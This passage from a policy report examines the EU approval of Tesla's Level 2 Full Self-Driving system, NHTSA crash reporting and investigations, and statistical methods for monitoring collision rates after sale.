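The committee discussed the system in June and October 2026 without voting. The draft agenda for its 15 December meeting lists the Dutch request "with possible vote", and on 1 December ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote at that meeting as only possible.

Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so without them almost every other country would have to vote in favour to reach 65%. Germany agreed to support approval after Tesla accepted a lower cap on how far the car may exceed the speed limit. In July France considered the safety guarantees insufficient, but on 4 December its transport minister announced that it would vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). Nearly a dozen countries have recognised the Dutch approval.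 If they all vote for it too, the total should be close to the 15 states required.

France changed its position after its technical services road-tested two cars that Tesla supplied. Lautier, in *Tesla FSD*, notes that the minister disclosed neither the test protocol nor the changes Tesla made at France's request. A second authority's tests are a valuable check on the first's, but without the protocol nobody can tell whether France tested what RDW had missed or repeated RDW's drives.

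### What outsiders can check

| Checklist item | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed level | Level 2, with the driver responsible | |
| Target | Safety at least equivalent to current requirements | The measure and margin RDW used |
| Evidence for the system | Tesla's summaries and North American collision tables | RDW's test results and its comparison with recent Teslas |
| Evidence for the human | Summaries of driver warnings, fatigue and mirror checks | Any staged failures with ordinary buyers |
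| Independence | RDW's statement that it tested the car and checked Tesla's data | The protocol and the reviewers' findings |
| Conditions of sale | Driver monitoring and monthly reports to RDW | The reports |

RDW says it can't always disclose substantive information because manufacturers share commercially sensitive material with it. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, experts in European vehicle-safety law object that RDW is withholding far too much. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping its software and camera designs secret, but a competitor seems much less likely to benefit from knowing the number of collisions, the definition of a collision, or the share of volunteers who missed a staged failure.

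The approval may well be sound. RDW had access to far more evidence than the public does, tested the car for 18 months and required monthly reports instead of yearly ones. But an independent assessor with only the published evidence could not complete the checklist, and would have to trust RDW on the buyers' miss probability and the comparison with ordinary driving, the two items that matter most for a Level 2 sale. ETSC suggests Tesla give its data to a university for verification, which would solve much of the problem without making trade secrets public.

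### How Level 3 approvals differ

Authorities have approved Level 3 features only under much narrower conditions. This makes sense because the manufacturer has to choose roads and speeds at which the software hardly ever fails silently.

| Car | Approval and sale | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Legend | Japan, 2021, 100 cars for lease | Congested expressways, up to 50 km/h |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS | Germany, on sale from 2022 | Motorways, up to 60 km/h, raised to 95 km/h in 2025 |
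| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS | Nevada and California, approved in 2023 | Certain freeways in daylight, up to 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| BMW 7 Series | Germany, on sale from 2024 | Motorways, up to 60 km/h, including at night |
| Changan Deepal SL03 | China, approved in December 2025 for a pilot | Congested roads in Chongqing, up to 50 km/h |
| Arcfox Alpha S | China, approved in December 2025 for a pilot | Expressways in Beijing, up to 80 km/h |

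The two Chinese approvals were for trials by designated fleet operators on specified roads, so they didn't allow ordinary buyers to use the features.

Low speeds make silent failures rarer and less harmful. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 93 metres from 130 km/h. At the lower speed, its sensors can therefore detect a stalled car much later and still prevent a collision. Motorways also keep pedestrians and cyclists away, and in a traffic jam the vehicle ahead has usually just driven over the same stretch of road.

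The amount of test driving was not obviously larger than for Tesla's Level 2 system. Honda said it had simulated about 10 million situations and driven about 1.3 million km on expressways. Even with no collisions, that distance would leave an upper limit on the collision rate of 2.3 per million km. The German authority approved the Mercedes under UN Regulation 157, which includes the ten-second handover. Approval combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents with track and road tests, but sets no minimum distance that would establish a collision rate. Nevada relied on Mercedes's own certification, while California issued a deployment permit. Each authority relied more on the narrow operating conditions and on engineering arguments than on statistics.

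Several manufacturers have given up on these features or postponed them. Audi announced one for its A8 in 2017 and abandoned it in 2020 without activating it for customers. Honda ended production of the Legend soon after leasing its 100 cars. Reuters reported in 2025 that Stellantis had shelved a feature it had developed for speeds up to 60 km/h because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand. In early 2026 Mercedes left its system out of the revised S-Class, and BMW reportedly planned to do the same with the revised 7 Series.

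These withdrawals are not evidence that the features were dangerous. A system that works only in motorway traffic jams and needs expensive sensors and backup brakes and steering is hard to sell. A Level 2 system can work on far more roads at a lower cost because the driver catches its mistakes. Mercedes and BMW now focus more on such systems. If other manufacturers follow, more buyers will have to supervise capable software on city streets, and authorities will need better measurements of how well they supervise it.

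## Watching the vehicles after sale

Once the vehicle is on sale, its buyers soon drive much further than the test fleet did. The Dutch Teslas covered 24 million km in about two months, so they needed less than a week to match the example fleet's 2 million. The manufacturer and the authority can then check the prediction they based the sale on, if they collect the right data.

### What to record

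| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every collision, its severity, and the time since the feature was last active | To compare with the predicted rate |
| Distance with the feature on, by road type, light and weather | To work out how many collisions to expect |
| Takeovers, who started them, and how much time was left | To see whether buyers still catch errors |
| Attention warnings, and how quickly drivers respond | To notice growing inattention before it causes collisions |
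| Software version | To trace a change to an update |

Takeovers after sale are as easy to misread as those in the tests. The test drivers took over from possible silent failures 25 times per million km. If buyers do so less often, they may be waiting longer and finding that the car handles the situation, or they may be failing to notice the car's errors. The second explanation becomes more likely if their takeovers tend to happen in the last second before an impact.

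A fall in attention warnings is just as ambiguous. Drivers may be watching the road more, or they may have learned how to avoid triggering the camera's warnings without paying attention. A software update may also have made the warning less sensitive, which is one reason to record the software version with every warning.

### Checking the prediction

Suppose the example fleet's manufacturer stages the extra failures that the authority asked for, and finds that buyers miss only 5% of silent failures and 5% of takeover requests. The authority then allows a Level 2 sale with a predicted rate of 0.5 collisions per million km. Buyers drive 10 million km with the feature on and have 12 collisions. The check takes three steps:

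1. Multiply the predicted rate by the distance. The result is 0.5 × 10 = 5 expected collisions.
2. Calculate the chance of each possible count from the Poisson distribution: chance of exactly k collisions = e^(−5) × 5^k / k!
3. Add up the chances for 0 to 11 collisions, which come to about 99.5%. The chance of 12 or more is the remaining 0.5%.

Either the buyers had very bad luck or the prediction was too low. That is enough reason to reassess the vehicle's risk, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is more dangerous than human drivers, who would have about 10 collisions over the same distance.

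| Collisions in 10 million km | Chance if the true rate is 0.5, as predicted | Chance if the true rate is 1, the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% | 78% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 54% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 30% |
| 18 or more | Less than 0.001% | 1.4% |

As the right-hand column shows, if the vehicle has twice the predicted collision rate, an authority that waits for 12 collisions has only a 30% chance of noticing within 10 million km. After 40 million km, when 20 collisions are predicted, the equivalent threshold is 33, and the chance of noticing rises to about 88%. A fleet as large as the Dutch one would drive that far in under four months.

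Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the authority tests each month's data separately and reacts to any result that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if nothing were wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is up to 46%. With a limit of 0.5% instead of 5%, it is at most 6%.

The authority should also find out where buyers drove before it blames the software. Suppose the predicted rates were 0.3 collisions per million km on motorways and 1.3 in towns, and buyers were expected to do 80% of their driving on motorways. If they do only half of it there, the expected number of collisions over 10 million km rises from 5 to 8, and the chance of 12 or more is 11%. The software may then be no worse than predicted, but the authority still has to decide whether to allow this much driving in towns, where the risk is higher.

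Separating the collisions by software version can reveal more. If 3 of the 12 collisions happened in 8 million km on the old version and 9 in 2 million km on a new one, the old version did slightly better than predicted. The new one had 9 collisions where 1 was expected, which would happen by chance about one time in a million.

### The American crash-reporting order

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company must report a crash on a public road if the feature was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results:

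| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the hitting |

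The five days begin when the company learns of the crash, even if it has only an unverified claim from a customer. Until 2025 companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), NHTSA's request to continue collecting the reports, explains that the agency's follow-up often took several days to begin, so the one-day deadline mostly forced companies to keep staff available at weekends.

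The most serious gap in the crash data is the distance driven. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have made or how far those vehicles drive. Nobody can carry out the Poisson check without knowing the distance. For the example fleet, 12 collisions in 10 million km would be alarming, while 12 in 100 million km would be far fewer than the 50 predicted.

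Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA still receives the full text. An outside assessor needs these fields more than almost any others, because they help show which software was running, whether it was supposed to work there, and what the driver did. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from such redacted records. (Autopilot is Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system.)

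The data can also make a carmaker look worse for monitoring its cars more carefully. Suppose two carmakers each have 20 reportable crashes. One learns of all 20 because its cars transmit data automatically, while the other relies on owners' reports and learns of 10. In the published data, the first would appear to have twice as many crashes. For this reason, NHTSA cautions against treating the reports as representative of all crashes.

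The order is meant to identify possible defects, which doesn't require crash rates. But NHTSA evidently has a use for distance data, because it has asked Tesla for it in two investigations. A monthly figure for the distance driven on each software version would add little to the 19,208 hours a year that Roach estimates the reporting already takes.

### Moves that leave the driver too little time

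NHTSA opened one of these investigations on 7 October 2025, after complaints that Teslas using FSD had broken traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles and reports 58 incidents. These include 14 crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

Most of the reports fall into two groups. In the first, the car drove through a red light, in some cases after coming to a complete stop. This group includes 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports, four of which involved injuries. In the second, the car entered or tried to enter a lane for oncoming traffic. There were another 18 complaints of this kind, two media reports and two crash reports.

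A driver waiting at a red light has little reason to expect the car to move. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it will travel 9 metres in three seconds, which could put it in the path of crossing traffic. The drivers on the Swedish test track also had about three seconds to respond, and many crashed.

NHTSA accepts that a Level 2 driver is responsible at all times, but it is examining whether some of FSD's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision". This matters because the miss probability in the Level 2 calculation assumes that the driver had time to take over. If the car swerves into oncoming traffic half a second before an impact, even a perfect supervisor can't prevent the collision, so the collision should count in the term for those that the automation adds.

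In its follow-up letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes what the system detected and planned, which warnings it gave and what the driver did. The timeline is the more valuable request because an outsider could use it to check Tesla's assessment, and Tesla has an interest in concluding that an attentive driver had enough time.

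Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by the time of the letter, but publicity about the investigation could explain the increase. Complaints are also only allegations, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing the distance driven. Stronger evidence is that several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault in the system rather than careless drivers. Tesla has since taken action at that junction, but that doesn't show that the car will handle similar junctions elsewhere.

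### Crashes in poor visibility

The other investigation grew out of the crash-reporting order. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

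FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes of the same kind, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

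These failures are silent, or nearly silent, and happen in conditions where a person also sees badly, as in the low-sun example. The car may also keep driving smoothly until the end, so the driver gets no sign that the cameras are no longer detecting the road properly. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

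The letter asks Tesla why it changed the degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. The change gives some reason for concern, because people in the takeover experiments responded faster to requests they could hear. Tesla may have wanted false alarms to annoy drivers less. False alarms can also teach people to ignore an alert, and only an experiment could show whether that effect is larger than the delay from removing the chime.

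The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla or Musk, including a post claiming that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. Most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish track had expected the car to act. Advertising that leads drivers to expect this could increase the miss probability even if the software doesn't change.

According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. Even if the update would have prevented all three, that leaves six others. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

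Nine crashes can't provide a miss probability, because the crash reports omit drivers who noticed the glare and took over in time. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 in June 2024, so a check of the collision rate in spring 2024 would have missed it.

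NHTSA has now asked for the distance driven in each mode, including manual driving, for each month since July 2024. The request counts a crash if FSD was active in the 15 seconds before it, while the reporting order uses 30 seconds. Anyone combining the two sets of data would have to allow for that difference.

Neither investigation had established a defect when these documents were written, but both give reasons to doubt the assumption that drivers will intervene. In the traffic-law cases, drivers may have had too little time to intervene, and in the visibility cases, they may not have known they needed to.

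### European reporting and the lower speed margin

The EU's vehicle-approval regulation also requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities immediately if it learns that its vehicle presents a serious risk. UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority of safety-critical events involving a driver control assistance system, in addition to submitting regular reports. RDW says it continues to monitor the system on the road. The public can't see the manufacturers' reports, so outsiders know even less about individual European crashes than about American ones.

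An authority can also change an approved system without evidence from crashes. On 3 November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved a lower speed margin for Tesla's system, which it had provisionally approved in April. The driver can now let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, down from 50%. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the margin also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and that other speed-related functions, which RDW didn't name, are off by default.

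In a 30 km/h zone, the change lowers the highest permitted setting from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. Suppose a child steps out 16 metres ahead, and one second later the car begins braking at 7 metres per second squared. At 33 km/h, the car stops just short of the child, but at 45 km/h it hits the child at about 37 km/h.

RDW called the changes minor, so the approval remained valid. It said it had checked how the car behaves after the changes and found no undesirable effects. Tesla requested the changes, but they include the cap that Germany had demanded. Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* (2026) adds that Belgian road-safety organisations had reported problems in 30 km/h zones, and that RDW approved further changes to the driver warnings on 16 November.

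The lower margin is sensible, and it shows that an authority can restrict a feature in cars people already own, because Tesla can deliver the change as a software update. It is weaker evidence that the monitoring works, because RDW's announcements don't link the change to collisions or to the monthly reports, and a 50% margin should have looked doubtful before the first car was sold. The Dutch cars also drove their 24 million km under the old setting, so RDW has to monitor the updated version separately.

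### Matching the action to the finding

| Finding | Action | Evidence needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the extra collisions happen in one condition | Restrict the feature to other conditions | Proof that the car recognises the condition |
| Drivers had looked away before the collisions | Strengthen the monitoring | Staged failures with the new monitoring |
| The car repeats an error, or acts too suddenly for an attentive driver | Change the software | Replays of the old failures, and driving on the new version |
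| The collision rate is clearly above the benchmark, or a serious failure has no known cause | Suspend the feature | A new assessment |

Restricting the feature keeps its benefit where it works. In the low-sun example, switching it off in low sun would reduce its collision rate from 1.85 to 0.1 per million km, though people would then have to drive through the glare themselves. But a car that fails to detect glare with its cameras can't use the same cameras to enforce the restriction. It could work out the sun's position from the time and its location instead. Fog is harder, and might require another sensor or a weather service.

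Stronger driver monitoring helps if the recordings show drivers reading messages, but it will do little for drivers who watched the road and expected the car to brake. If drivers had no time to respond, the manufacturer has to change the software and should restrict or suspend the feature until the change is ready.

The authority should set its limits before the sale, when nobody yet knows whom those limits will disadvantage. For the example fleet, it could reopen the case at 12 collisions in 10 million km and suspend the feature at 18, since a fleet that matched the benchmark would have 18 or more only 1.4% of the time. It should act sooner if investigators can reproduce a dangerous fault, such as repeatedly driving through the same red light, because waiting for a statistically significant number of collisions would mean waiting for more people to get hurt.

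Suspending a safe feature can also lead to collisions. If the true rate is 0.5 collisions per million km with the feature and 1 without it, suspending it for 10 million km of driving causes 5 extra collisions. Leaving a feature with a rate of 2 in use for the same distance causes 10 extra. Owners of Level 2 vehicles can still drive them by hand, so a temporary suspension is easier to justify than it would be for a driverless taxi service that people depend on.

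The authority should also treat missing data as a finding. If a manufacturer can't establish how far its customers drove with the feature on, or which crashes involved it, the authority can't check the prediction that justified the sale. It should set a deadline for supplying the data and suspend the feature if the manufacturer misses it.
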